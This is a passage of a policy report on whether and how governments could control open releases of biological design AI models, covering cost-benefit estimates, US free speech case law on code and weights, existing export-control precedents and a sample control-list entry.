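This example uses invented numbers. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000 a year (*a* = 0.0001), an attack would cost $1 trillion, and the control costs researchers $10 million a year. If the control stops 30% of attackers, it prevents an expected loss of 0.0001 × 0.3 × $1 trillion, or $30 million a year, for a net gain of $20 million a year. If it stops only 5%, it prevents an expected loss of $5 million a year, for a net loss of $5 million a year.

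| Share of attackers stopped | Substitute after six months | Substitute after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Gain of $10 million | Gain of $60 million |
| 5% | Loss of $2.5 million | Loss of $15 million |

These totals leave out the cost of setting up the control. With a fixed cost of $20 million, even the version that stops 30% of attackers would lose $10 million if a substitute appeared after six months, though it would gain $40 million if the substitute took three years.

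A longer delay does not help if the control stops too few attackers, because it also burdens researchers for longer. With these numbers, the control must stop more than 10% of attackers for any delay to be worthwhile. The share might exceed 10% if many attackers were skilled groups that depend on downloads. It could easily be lower if most of the danger came from states that can train their own models or from people misusing the tools inside the exporting country.

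The result also depends heavily on figures that nobody has measured. If the control stops 30% of attackers, it costs more each year than it is expected to save once the chance of an attack falls below about 1 in 30,000. If an attack would cost $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the control needs to stop only 1% of attackers to cover its yearly cost. People who agree about how easily tools can be copied may therefore disagree about a control because they differ about the worst pandemics.

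Costs and benefits can both continue after a substitute appears, although the formula treats them as ending then. Officials may keep requiring licences for a tool long after it has an open equivalent. If the first control in the example stayed in force for three years but a substitute appeared after six months, it would prevent $15 million in expected losses and could cost researchers up to $30 million. The benefit would also outlast the delay if defenders used those six months to make a lasting improvement, such as better DNA screening.

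## Would a licence to publish survive free speech law?

In the United States, a licence requirement would probably survive a free speech challenge if it covered only the weights of tools with a demonstrated weapons function and let developers bring their case before a judge quickly. A requirement covering all biological design tools would probably fail, at least where it applied to source code. Both predictions are uncertain because the law on model weights is unsettled and appeals courts disagree about when computer code is speech.

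The issue seldom comes up today because published tools are exempt from the EAR. Harvard Law Review says this exemption codifies the values of the First Amendment, which bars laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Congress has barred the president from using emergency sanctions powers against "informational materials", but the statute behind the EAR has no such limit. If BIS removed the exemption for some design tools, a developer who wanted to post one would have to rely mainly on the Constitution.

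### Why courts distrust licences to speak

A prior restraint bans speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume such bans are invalid and, according to FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy*, accept them only in the narrowest circumstances. One reason is that the public cannot judge whether officials were right to suppress something it has never seen. Officials also have an incentive to refuse, since they risk blame for approving a dangerous publication but rarely for blocking a harmless one. A licence requirement also burdens every applicant, while punishment falls only on people the government can convict.

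In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Eight years later a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped that case after a newspaper published similar information, so no appeals court ruled on the judge's order. The order is a useful precedent for a government worried about weapons knowledge, but a weak one, because other courts don't have to follow a trial judge's decision.

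### Encryption code

Export rules first conflicted with published code over encryption software, which scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics professor, wanted to post online an encryption program called Snuffle that he had written as a student, but the rules required him to get a licence first. On 25 August 1997 a federal judge in California ruled that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

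The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the ruling two to one in May 1999. Judge Betty Fletcher called the rules a "prepublication licensing scheme". The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy* reported her reasoning that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The majority had evidence that cryptographers used source code for peer review and to state hypotheses precisely. The majority took no position on object code because the record contained nothing about expressive uses of it.

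The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool for operating computers. On this view, according to a summary from the Internet Library of Law and Court Decisions, Bernstein could not challenge the rules as a whole, because they were not narrowly aimed at expression. The third judge joined the majority but found merit in the dissent and suggested that the Supreme Court might review the case.

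The appeals ruling lost its force within five months, when Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, ordered a rehearing before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. The government then relaxed the encryption rules, and the rehearing never took place. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States* still calls the 1997 trial court ruling the leading case on encryption and speech, but no other court has to follow that ruling.

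*Junger v. Daley* (2000) has more authority because its holding still binds federal trial courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code he had written to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit, which covers those four states, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can.

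But the Sixth Circuit did not strike down the licence requirement. It held that the code's function matters when a court decides whether the government may regulate the speech. For that decision, it called for intermediate scrutiny, under which a rule must serve an important interest without restricting substantially more speech than necessary. It sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules met that standard.

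A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit in New York ruled against a defendant who had posted code that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court treated both the source code and the object code as speech, since programmers could understand them, but upheld the law against distributing such code because the law targeted what the code did.

### Gun files

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, began publishing files for 3D-printed guns in 2012. The State Department ordered it to take them down under the export rules for military items. According to The Texas Tribune's *Following lawsuits, Texas company's plans to upload blueprints for 3D-printed guns* (2018), company founder Cody Wilson and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued in 2015. They argued that code is language and language is speech.

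In 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, refused to block the State Department's rules while the suit continued. The majority thought the public interest in national security outweighed the temporary harm to the company, and did not decide whether the rules violated the First Amendment. The dissenting judge would have treated the rules as a prior restraint. This is the closest an appeals court has come to deciding whether an export control on downloadable weapons files violates the First Amendment.

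The federal government settled in 2018 and agreed to let the company publish, according to the Cato Institute's *Yes, Washington, First Amendment Even Protects Firearm Blueprints*. A group of states sued to stop the settlement, arguing in part that the government had skipped required procedures. Judge Robert Lasnik in Seattle kept the files offline, Vanian (2018) reported in *3D-Printed Gun Blueprints Aren’t Allowed Online, Federal Judge Rules*. He accepted that the order burdened the company's First Amendment rights but found those burdens "dwarfed by the irreparable harms" the states were likely to suffer, in a passage quoted by BGR. The order weighed harms while the lawsuit was pending and did not hold that gun files fall outside the First Amendment.

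The most important recent ruling concerns a New Jersey law rather than an export rule. In November 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to send digital instructions for printing a gun to anyone in the state who was not registered or licensed as a manufacturer. Defense Distributed challenged the law and lost in the Third Circuit on 12 February 2026. Judge Krause wrote in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) that the First Amendment can cover code, but not "purely functional code" that has no expressive purpose or use.

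To decide whether free speech law covers code, a court in the Third Circuit must now consider the code's technical nature, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose, and what it communicates. Krause rejected the Sixth Circuit's comparison with music because writing a score cannot by itself carry out a task. She preferred to compare code with aeronautical charts, which convey information but which courts have treated as technical products, like a compass.

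Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain what its files contained or how people used them. The trial court had offered it a chance to add those facts, but it declined. The Third Circuit did not decide whether gun files are speech, or whether New Jersey's law would be valid if they were. *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026), by Everytown Law, a gun-control group that filed a brief in the case, therefore overstates the ruling in its title. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) more accurately reports that protection will depend on how "expressive" judges consider the code.

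The ruling binds federal trial courts only in New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, but a court in Florida adopted its test two weeks later in *CTRLPew v. Chiu* and denied a publisher temporary relief. In August 2026 Defense Distributed's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to resolve the ruling's conflict with *Junger*. New Jersey waived its right to respond, but the Court asked it to respond anyway, and it filed its opposition on 25 November (U.S. Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026). The Court had not announced by early December whether it would take the case.

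### Are weights speech?

A person would learn no more from reading a weights file than from reading object code, and probably less. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights serve mainly as instructions for machines. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also conclude that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights.

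Yet scientists publish weights as findings. A laboratory that says its model can predict the effects of mutations may release the weights so that others can check the claim, and some researchers study weights to learn which biological patterns a model has picked up. These facts resemble the evidence about peer review that helped Bernstein. The Third Circuit found this kind of detail missing from Defense Distributed's complaint, so a university laboratory could probably present a better case than the gun company did.

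Scientists usually check a model by running it, much as they might use a microscope to check one another's findings. Few people would call a licence requirement for microscopes a restriction on speech. The comparison works well for a weights file sent alone, but less well for a release that combines a paper, source code and weights, because the researchers are then plainly communicating something and the weights are part of their evidence.

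Several arguments for protecting AI models depend on language. According to an essay in Lawfare, large language models have a claim to count as "pure speech" because they model expressive activity. Protein generators learn from amino acid sequences, which evolved and were not written to express anything. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) relies partly on developers' editorial choices in selecting training data and designing guardrails. Evo 2's developers made such a choice when they left some data out, but the DNA sequences the model generates do not convey that choice to users.

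Barthold's other argument, that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, applies more easily to biological design tools. Scientists who wanted to download a restricted tool could sue in their own name, much as the Second Amendment Foundation sued on behalf of members who wanted gun files.

Salib offers a middle position that may suit design tools best. He argues that AI outputs are not protected speech without a protected speaker. But the First Amendment still applies, he says, though less strictly, when the government regulates tools that help people speak, such as loudspeakers. Restricting a tool that scientists need for their research and papers could raise the same First Amendment concern.

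### The case for each side

The government would first defend a licence by arguing that it regulates what software does. The licence could control only the file that lets a computer produce designs, leaving the paper, the data and the laboratory's opinions alone. Krause noted that laws against distributing destructive viruses or ransomware do not automatically violate coders' freedom of expression, and the Second Circuit upheld a ban on code for copying films because of what the code did. The government could argue that a tool able to help make a biological weapon is at least as suitable for regulation as one that copies films.

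The government would also argue that punishment comes too late. The usual preference for punishing speech after publication rests on the assumption that the harm is limited or that a court can remedy it. Nobody can recall weights after an open release, and the developer may have had no bad intent to punish. The government would also ask judges to defer to its assessment of the danger. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose its American market. The Court assumed that the law burdened speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and gave substantial weight to the government's national security judgments.

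A publisher would reply that a person who must ask an official before posting research faces a prior restraint, whatever the official calls the file. In their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* for Defense Distributed, Blackman and Flores (2026) argue that the Third Circuit considered function too early. They point out that threats and incitement also have practical effects, but courts still treat them as speech before asking whether the government may punish them. If courts can exclude code from the First Amendment at the outset because of what it does, the government may never have to justify its rule. They also object that people working with unfamiliar technology would need expert technical detail just to start a case.

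The publisher could add that any harm depends on what someone else does later. *The Right to Code and Share Arms* (Blackman, 2020) distinguishes sharing gun files from using them. Governments can likewise punish people who build biological weapons without restricting everyone who publishes a protein model. The evidence on substitutes would also help the publisher, because if another developer can release an equivalent model in six months, the government must explain why a brief delay justifies restricting lawful research.

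Both sides have a serious case, but the government's is stronger for restricting model weights than for restricting source code. Because a competent team can often rebuild a model without its weights, restricting them may achieve the least, even though it is the easiest restriction to defend in court.

### Building speech protections into a licence

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) proposes building First Amendment protections into any regime that licenses model weights, so that governments can regulate without first settling whether weights are speech. This seems prudent, because a government that skipped the protections could lose the whole regime if a court later decided that weights were speech. If courts decided the opposite, the protections would have taken some time and effort but would still have limited arbitrary refusals.

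The Supreme Court set out the basic safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. A licensing office may hold up speech only for a short, fixed period before a court reviews the decision, and the court must rule promptly. The government must bring the case and prove that suppression is justified. Fletcher applied similar requirements to encryption licences in 1999.

Ordinary export licensing falls short of these standards. American agencies have 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the president, and Fletcher objected that no deadline applied after a referral. The Export Control Reform Act also shields most licensing decisions from the usual court review of agency action, although developers can still bring constitutional claims. To meet the *Freedman* standards, a licence for weights would need a separate procedure. For example, BIS might have 30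 days to test a model, after which it would have to let the developer publish or ask a judge to stop the release. If necessary, BIS could show the judge sensitive evidence in private.

The government might argue that it does not need all these safeguards. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a permit system for park events did not need them because it did not depend on what people planned to say. A licence based purely on a model's measured abilities might be treated the same way. But an official who decides whether scientists may publish a virus model is much closer to a censor than one who allocates space in a park.

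### Two possible rules

If BIS required a licence to publish *any* biological design tool, the rule would cover many tools with no obvious use in a weapon. If the rule covered source code, a court following *Junger* would treat it as a restriction on speech and probably find that it burdened far more speech than necessary. Even in the Third Circuit, a laboratory could show that its programmers used the code to explain their methods to others.

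Aiming the rule at publication would also weaken the government's argument about function. The dissenting judge in *Bernstein* thought the encryption rules were not narrowly directed at expression, but it would be hard to say the same of a rule that required a licence to publish. Officials also could not test so many models within a short deadline, so they would have to approve most of them unexamined or delay harmless research.

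A version of the rule that covered only weights would have a better chance. If a court held that weights were not speech, the government would need only a rational reason for even a very broad rule. Mark and Scher nevertheless classify restrictions on open release as an administrative prior restraint. A companion page, Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, describes the analysis as only a starting point.

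Now suppose the rule covered only the weights of models that had passed a defined threshold in tests of their ability to make a listed pathogen or toxin more dangerous. Developers could still publish their papers and source code, and could share the weights with vetted users during the government's review. This rule would restrict much less speech. With the *Freedman* safeguards, it would probably survive intermediate scrutiny if the government could show that the tests measured a real danger and that delaying release would help reduce it.

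The rule's legality would depend heavily on the word "demonstrated". Defense Distributed also argued that New Jersey's law was too vague because it covered files that "may be used" to print a gun. The Third Circuit disagreed, because the law named a narrow category of files and a specific function that a jury could check. With a published test threshold, developers could similarly tell whether the rule covered their model. They could not tell under a rule against models that "could contribute to" a biological weapon, since almost any protein model might.

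The narrow rule could still fail if a court treated weights as fully protected speech and applied the strict standard for prior restraints. The government would then need evidence of grave and fairly direct harm, which published studies of design tools have not yet provided. A computer test that predicts a dangerous mutation is weaker evidence than a file that someone has already used to print a working gun.

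### Academic freedom in Europe

A European laboratory would rely on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 13 provides that scientific research "shall be free of constraint" and that governments must respect academic freedom. Since it protects research itself as well as expression, the laboratory would have less need to show that weights are speech. In 2020 the Court of Justice ruled against Hungary over a law that had forced a university to move most of its teaching abroad, and said that academic freedom includes the freedom to disseminate information and distribute knowledge. But Article 52 allows limits that have a legal basis, respect the essence of the right and are necessary and proportionate to a public aim such as security. The Charter has no special presumption against prior restraints, so the dispute would mostly be about proportionality. It would be hard to justify requiring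 a licence for every design tool on that test, but much easier to justify requiring one for a few tools with tested weapons abilities. The Charter applies to national authorities when they implement EU law, as the Dutch officials did when they required a licence for Ron Fouchier's paper.

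## How could a control on open releases be written?

To control open releases of biological design tools, a government would need a control list entry that covers the tools and an exception to the public-domain exemption, so that posting a listed tool no longer frees it from control. The United States has written such exceptions for encryption software and for files used to make guns. The list entry would be harder to write, because nobody has agreed on a test that separates dangerous design tools from harmless ones.

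Listing models and removing the exemption would each work badly alone. The Australia Group's entry on synthesizer software doesn't stop anyone from posting that software, because the exemption still applies. If BIS removed the exemption for all biological models without listing any, most of them would be EAR99 items. Their makers would rarely need a licence but would have to keep the models out of embargoed countries, which is hard with a public download page.

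### Encryption source code

Published encryption software in entry 5D002 of the US control list stays subject to the Export Administration Regulations unless it meets extra conditions, according to the eCFR text of section 734.7. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.15 Encryption items* explains that the government controls this software because of its "functional capacity to encrypt information", not because of any ideas it may convey. Officials drafting a rule on model weights would probably make the same argument, partly to prepare for a free speech challenge.

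The encryption rules also cover uploads. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.17 Export of encryption source code and object code software* treats making controlled encryption code available online to people abroad as an export unless the person posting it takes adequate precautions. For some products, these include checking that a foreign downloader's address does not belong to a government, warning that export rules apply, and requiring the downloader to confirm that the software is not meant for government use. Such checks would do little to control access to biological design tools. A secret weapons programme would be unlikely to download a virus model from a government address, and a terrorist would simply give the required confirmation.

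The rules for publishing encryption code have loosened a lot since Daniel Bernstein needed a licence to post Snuffle. Some encryption exports later faced a 30-day waiting period, which a rule in the Federal Register (2000) removed for certain destinations. For public source code, developers eventually only had to email officials the code's web address or a copy of it. Goodwin's *Spring Cleaning* (2021) reports that BIS ended even this requirement for most public source code on 29 March 2021.

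Developers must still send the email if their code uses "non-standard cryptography". According to the law firm Wiley's *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls, Reporting Requirements*, this generally means proprietary or unpublished methods that no recognised standards body has approved. The Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* gives open-source projects a two-part test. The code must be publicly available, and either it must use standard cryptography or the developer must have emailed the government about it.

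Developers don't have to wait for a reply, because public encryption source code stops being subject to the EAR once they send the email, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR*. That page is still worded as if every release needed an email, so careful developers might send one even though the regulation no longer requires it of most of them.

The encryption exception has lasted because it requires very little of publishers. It gives officials a record of where unusual code is, but no time to stop a release. A similar record of design tools would be useful to a government that currently learns about them from journals and websites, but it would need to cover updates. A developer who has given BIS the web address of encryption code does not have to report updates posted there. Under the same rule, a laboratory could replace a harmless model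 with a much more capable one at the same address without reporting it.

### Files for making guns

The firearm exception is stricter. Under section 734.7(c), software or technology for producing certain firearms, or their frames or receivers, remains subject to the EAR if someone posts it online in a form "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool. The publisher must get a licence before posting the file.

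BIS guidance, quoted in the Federal Register's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles*, explains that the rule also covers design files that a program can convert into machine instructions with little or no further input. Otherwise publishers could avoid the rule by skipping that easy conversion. Anyone unsure about a file can ask BIS for an official classification through a free online system.

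The exception took 16 months to come into force. It was part of a January 2020 rule that moved many firearms from the State Department's military list to the Commerce Department's control list. In March 2020, in a case brought by Washington state and others, a federal judge blocked the move for files used in 3D printing, so they stayed under the State Department's rules. The Ninth Circuit overturned that order, and the new control took effect on 26 May 2021. The exception is still in the regulations, which shows that BIS can write a lasting exception for downloadable files. It doesn't show that the exception keeps the files from people abroad, since many copies were already in circulation.

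The phrase "ready for insertion" works for guns because an examiner can load the file into a machine and see whether it makes a gun part. It would be a poor test for design tools, because all trained weights are ready to run, including those of harmless models, and they produce a design that someone still has to make and test. The gun rule better fits a finished DNA sequence that someone could send straight to a synthesizer.

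### The entry on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates export controls on conventional arms and general dual-use technology, much as the Australia Group does for chemical and biological items. In 2013 its 41 members agreed to control tools for breaking into computers. Britain and France negotiated these controls after the Arab Spring revealed that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents (Hinck 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*).

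The members defined "intrusion software" by what it does. It had to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and then either extract data or make a program carry out outside instructions by changing how the program runs. They listed software and equipment "specially designed" to create, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, as well as the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. They meant to control the kind of surveillance package that companies sold to police and intelligence agencies.

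In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2015) proposed to put the entry into American law, and received almost 300 comments. Security researchers write code that exploits a flaw to prove that the flaw exists, and they often send it to colleagues or software companies abroad. Attackers use much the same code. According to Hinck, BIS had indicated that potentially any such code sent abroad, or given to a foreign national, would need a licence. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told BIS that the rule was vague and overbroad, that it would directly affect research there, and that the agency's attempt to explain it had not helped.

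The proposal also had no exception for security research. Wiggin and Dana's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software* reports that more than a hundred members of Congress asked the president's national security adviser to intervene. BIS dropped the proposal before it became law in the United States, so the comments are good evidence of what researchers feared and of how many kinds of work the wording could cover, but not of how much research the rule would have prevented. The European Union added the entry to its list, but Hinck does not report how this affected researchers there.

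American negotiators failed to get narrower wording in 2016 but succeeded in December 2017. The Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) describes three changes. The entry now covers tools for "command and control" of intrusion software, instead of anything that operates or communicates with it. It also excludes technology that people exchange to report a vulnerability or respond to an attack, and software limited to basic updates. Hinck thought these changes addressed some of the researchers' concerns, but doubted that they protected legitimate tools used for other purposes.

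BIS then wrote a new rule that included a licence exception for exports to most destinations. The exception does not cover exports to some countries and some government users, or exports where the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a computer without its owner's permission. According to International Trade Insights, the rule's start date slipped from January to 7 March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

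The final rule exempts published software, so a researcher can still post an intrusion tool for everyone, and the rule offers no model for writing an exception to that exemption. The episode does show that a list entry describing what a tool does will also cover defenders who need tools that do the same thing. In biology, vaccine makers need to predict immune escape, and the team that tested DNA screening had to redesign toxins.

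Exemptions based on who receives an item and why are only partly useful for design tools. A government could exempt a virus model that a laboratory sends to a vaccine maker, but an open release has no particular recipient or purpose, so whoever writes the rule would have to decide whether the model is safe enough for everyone to have.

### Ways to define a controlled tool

A control would be easiest to apply if it were defined by the amount of computing used in training. Developers usually know how much they used, and officials can check the figure without running the model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for biological models. Developers who crossed it had to report to the government but did not need a licence. CEPA's *Curbing Code* reported early signs that American officials would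 base export controls on computing power too, as they later did in entry 4E091.

But computing power is a poor measure of biological danger. Training RoseTTAFold took about 1/270 of the computing in the order's threshold, and training ProtBERT about 1/17. Moulange and colleagues conclude that controls based on computing are impractical for most of these tools. A threshold low enough to cover small virus models would also cover many harmless ones. Fine-tuning is another problem because it needs little computing. If the rule counted only the fine-tuning, a dangerous specialised model could fall below the threshold. If it also counted the original training, it would cover every harmless adaptation of a large model.

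A definition based on training data would be better at identifying specialised tools. It could cover models trained on data about listed pathogens or toxins, and a laboratory could check its own records to see whether a model was covered. The 2023 order called for a study of the security implications of such data. But many general models are trained on large public databases that include viruses and toxins, so the definition would have to depend on whether the developer deliberately selected that data. It would also miss a general model that a user fine-tunes on such data after release. A list of known pathogens and toxins is also of limited use against new designs. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink expects design tools to make it easier to create harmful agents that do not resemble any known toxin or pathogen.

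Export controls have traditionally defined software by its intended function. The Australia Group's entry on synthesizer software and the Wassenaar entry both depend on what the software was designed to do. Developers can easily state a tool's purpose, but they can also describe it in a way that avoids the entry. Even with honest descriptions, this test could miss dangerous tools, because a model built to update vaccines could still help an attacker.

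A definition based on tested capability comes closest to the danger. Moulange and colleagues point to American policy on risky research, which lists "experiments of concern", such as those that change which hosts a pathogen can infect. The policy describes the result instead of the technology, so a rule on design tools could use similar categories. The researchers also note that the policy was contested and under revision, and they call for precise definitions of a "biological design tool of concern" but don't offer one. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, describes a similar option in which the government would identify the riskiest tools and require risk assessments and safeguards, such as giving unrestricted access only to researchers with relevant expertise.

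No suitable test exists yet. Computer tests measure only predictions, and laboratory tests are slow and could themselves be dangerous. Scores also depend on how testers set up the test, as the *DRYLAB-Bench* results with and without tools suggest. A test also measures a model only as it is when tested, and a user may later retrain it or combine it with other software.

The best compromise is probably to use training data to decide which models need testing, and to control models based on how capable they prove in those tests. That would spare most laboratories the cost of a test, but it would also exempt from testing some general models that might have failed.

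### A sample entry

The following entry writes that compromise in the style of a control list. The wording is illustrative, and no government has proposed it.

A control could cover the weights of a biological design model, whether classed as software or as technology, if the model meets two conditions. The developer must have trained or fine-tuned it on data selected for their relevance to a listed pathogen or toxin, and it must score above a published threshold in an official test of its ability to make a listed pathogen or toxin more dangerous. The public-domain exemption would apply to these weights only if the developer notified the licensing authority 30 days before release and the authority did not object. The control would not cover source code, papers, training data or databases of predictions. It would also exclude weights that score no higher than weights already available to the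 public, and transfers to named recipients for safety testing or for developing vaccines and treatments.

Note 1 excludes source code and papers from the rule, because the free speech objection is strongest there. Note 2 is the exception to the public-domain exemption. Note 3 is adapted from the fix to the Wassenaar entry, and would also remove one of the obstacles to safety testing that Bloomfield and colleagues describe. Note 4 ends the control once someone else has posted an equivalent, much as entry 4E091 did for some closed models.

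The table applies the entry to the four kinds of tool used throughout this report. A "wrong inclusion" is a tool that the entry restricts even though its open release would probably do more good than harm. A "wrong omission" is a dangerous use that the entry fails to prevent.

| Tool | Result | Possible wrong inclusion | Possible wrong omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure predictor | General models are not covered | None likely | Someone uses it to check dangerous designs from another tool |
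| Protein generator | Covered only if specialised in a listed toxin and above the threshold | A model for designing antidotes that scores highly | A general generator redesigns a toxin at a user's request |
| Genome language model | Covered only if specialised in a listed pathogen and above the threshold | A model for updating vaccines that scores highly | A user fine-tunes a general model on a listed virus after its release |
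| Design software for a synthesizer | Not covered, because the entry applies only to weights; the existing entry still applies | None | Software posted publicly remains exempt |

The most serious omission is the general protein generator. The team that tested DNA screening redesigned toxins with open-source software, but condition (a) would exempt a general tool from the official test. Removing that condition would fix the problem, but officials would then have to test more than a thousand models and decide what counts as a dangerous result. If matching a toxin's predicted shape were enough, the entry might cover nearly every good protein generator, even though a protein with the right predicted shape may not work. If the test required laboratory proof, few models would reach the threshold.

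A user who fine-tunes a general model is easier to cover in principle, because the new weights meet condition (a) and need their own notice. But that user may be anonymous or live in a country that has not adopted the entry. The original developer could reduce the risk by testing how easily others can add the missing ability, but the sample entry doesn't require this.

The entry relies on the Australia Group's lists of pathogens and toxins, so it also fails to cover a model specialised in an unlisted virus, however dangerous the virus is. Ron Fouchier made a similar complaint about the H7N9 flu strain in 2013. Adding unlisted agents "of similar danger" would close this gap, but it would make it much harder for developers to tell whether they needed permission.

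Vaccine models are the most important of the models that the entry would wrongly include. Note 3 lets their developers share weights privately with other vaccine researchers, but developers who wanted to post the weights publicly would have to wait 30 days and might face an objection. Some of these models may be dangerous enough to justify that. The entry applies equally to a vaccine model and a weapons model with the same abilities, and arguably it should, because an attacker could download either.

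Developers would need to know the test result before they finished their work. The official classifications under the firearm rule are a useful precedent. Officials could publish the test's threshold and general method but keep the questions confidential, and a laboratory could submit an early version of its model for an official answer.

### A licence or a waiting period

A control could require developers to get a licence before publishing, or to notify officials and wait a fixed period, after which they may publish unless officials have refused. Both rules can stop a dangerous release. But if officials were too overworked to review models in time, a licence requirement would hold up harmless models, while a duty to notify and wait would allow dangerous ones to be published.

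For design tools, the waiting period seems the better choice. Most releases are harmless, and the developers are often small laboratories that cannot wait long. A short deadline would also partly meet the *Freedman* safeguards, although officials who objected would still have to go to a judge.

The waiting period has to be long enough to test a model. Thirty days might allow a computer test of one model, but not laboratory work. If hundreds of laboratories sent notices each year, officials could examine only a few properly. The sample entry keeps the number down by requiring notice only for specialised models above the threshold, so whoever runs the official test would do most of the work.

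Requiring notice without a waiting period would be even less burdensome. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes an early warning system in which governments learn of dangerous AI capabilities and prepare for them, and uses a biological design tool as an example. Agencies would monitor the tool and others like it, and help DNA suppliers develop screening that does not rely only on similarity to known pathogens. They might also ask the developer to limit access to people with an institutional affiliation and a reasonable use. Government vaccine researchers could try the tool in their own work. These preparations would still be worthwhile after an open release, but it would be too late to ask the developer to limit access.

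Much of the recent debate about controlling open models concerns general-purpose AI. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that governments should abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims while imposing serious costs. An article in Just Security against blanket bans on software exports predicts that controls on open models would be porous, and proposes instead that how a developer releases each model should depend on the risk it poses. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but says their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks.

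These objections are strongest against a broad licence requirement. Someone who wants the method of release to depend on risk could accept a short review of a few specialised virus models, because a review is one way to find out how risky they are. A person who thinks models will spread despite controls would have less reason to accept it, since the same model could appear on a foreign website during the 30 days.

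### Acting alone or through the Australia Group

A government acting alone can move quickly, as Commerce did in June 2026 when its order against Anthropic took effect within hours. But Lawfare reports that the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, the next day and advertised access without borders. The timing shows how easily a foreign developer can offer an alternative when one country restricts its own developers, though it does not show that the order caused the release.

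Like China, which has considered controls on open-weight models, the United States has considered further unilateral steps. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the American government seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, which names organisations that face special licence requirements. The aim was to protect investment in American models, so the plan is not evidence of support for a control on biological design tools.

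The Australia Group would bring in most of the other large producers, but any participant could block the entry. Brockmann reports common complaints that such groups meet at most twice a year and lack high-level political support, but finds that the Australia Group has been the most consistent of them at agreeing changes to its lists. The group's standing meeting of technical experts on new technologies would be a natural place to develop an official test.

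National governments are sometimes slow to act on the group's decisions. The United States adopted the synthesizer software entry within two months, but it did not carry out decisions from the group's 2023 meetings until 23 December 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adopts New Chem-Bio Controls, Finalizes Automated Peptide Synthesizers Rule* (2024). A delay of a year or more would matter for design tools, because newer ones quickly replace the leading ones.

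Participants would also find a control on open releases harder to agree on than the synthesizer entry, which they adopted without changing the public-domain exemption. An exception to the exemption would affect universities in every participating country and revive the argument over Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention. Participants might prefer to rely on catch-all controls. Brockmann suggests that the group explain more clearly what lists cannot do and how controls on unlisted items apply to intangible transfers.

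Mistakes are also harder to correct once many countries have agreed to them. BIS could drop its 2015 proposal on intrusion software by itself, but changing the Wassenaar wording behind it took two years of negotiation with 40 other countries. By then the European Union had put the original wording on its own control list, and Israel, which was not a Wassenaar member, had a law that adopted Wassenaar controls automatically. An untested threshold for biological models could spread in the same way.

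One or more large producer countries could therefore try a notice and waiting period first, then propose it to the Australia Group once they know how well the test works. Developers in other countries could still post the same kinds of tool during the trial, so it would mainly be useful for showing whether officials can identify the dangerous models within 30 days.

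## Would other measures do the same job better?

Mandatory checks on DNA orders would probably prevent more misuse of biological design tools than an export control on the tools. The checks work whichever tool a buyer has used, even one that has been public for years, and they can cover buyers in the United States as well as abroad. But they do not stop a developer from posting a new and unusually dangerous model. Managed access and limits on sensitive data could keep such a model from spreading, provided developers cooperate or a law requires them to.

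These measures differ in whom they apply to, whether they still work once a tool is public, how much they burden researchers, and whether they are in force. An export control on open releases would do little about tools already public. The Australia Group's lists contain no entry for AI models.

### Checking DNA orders

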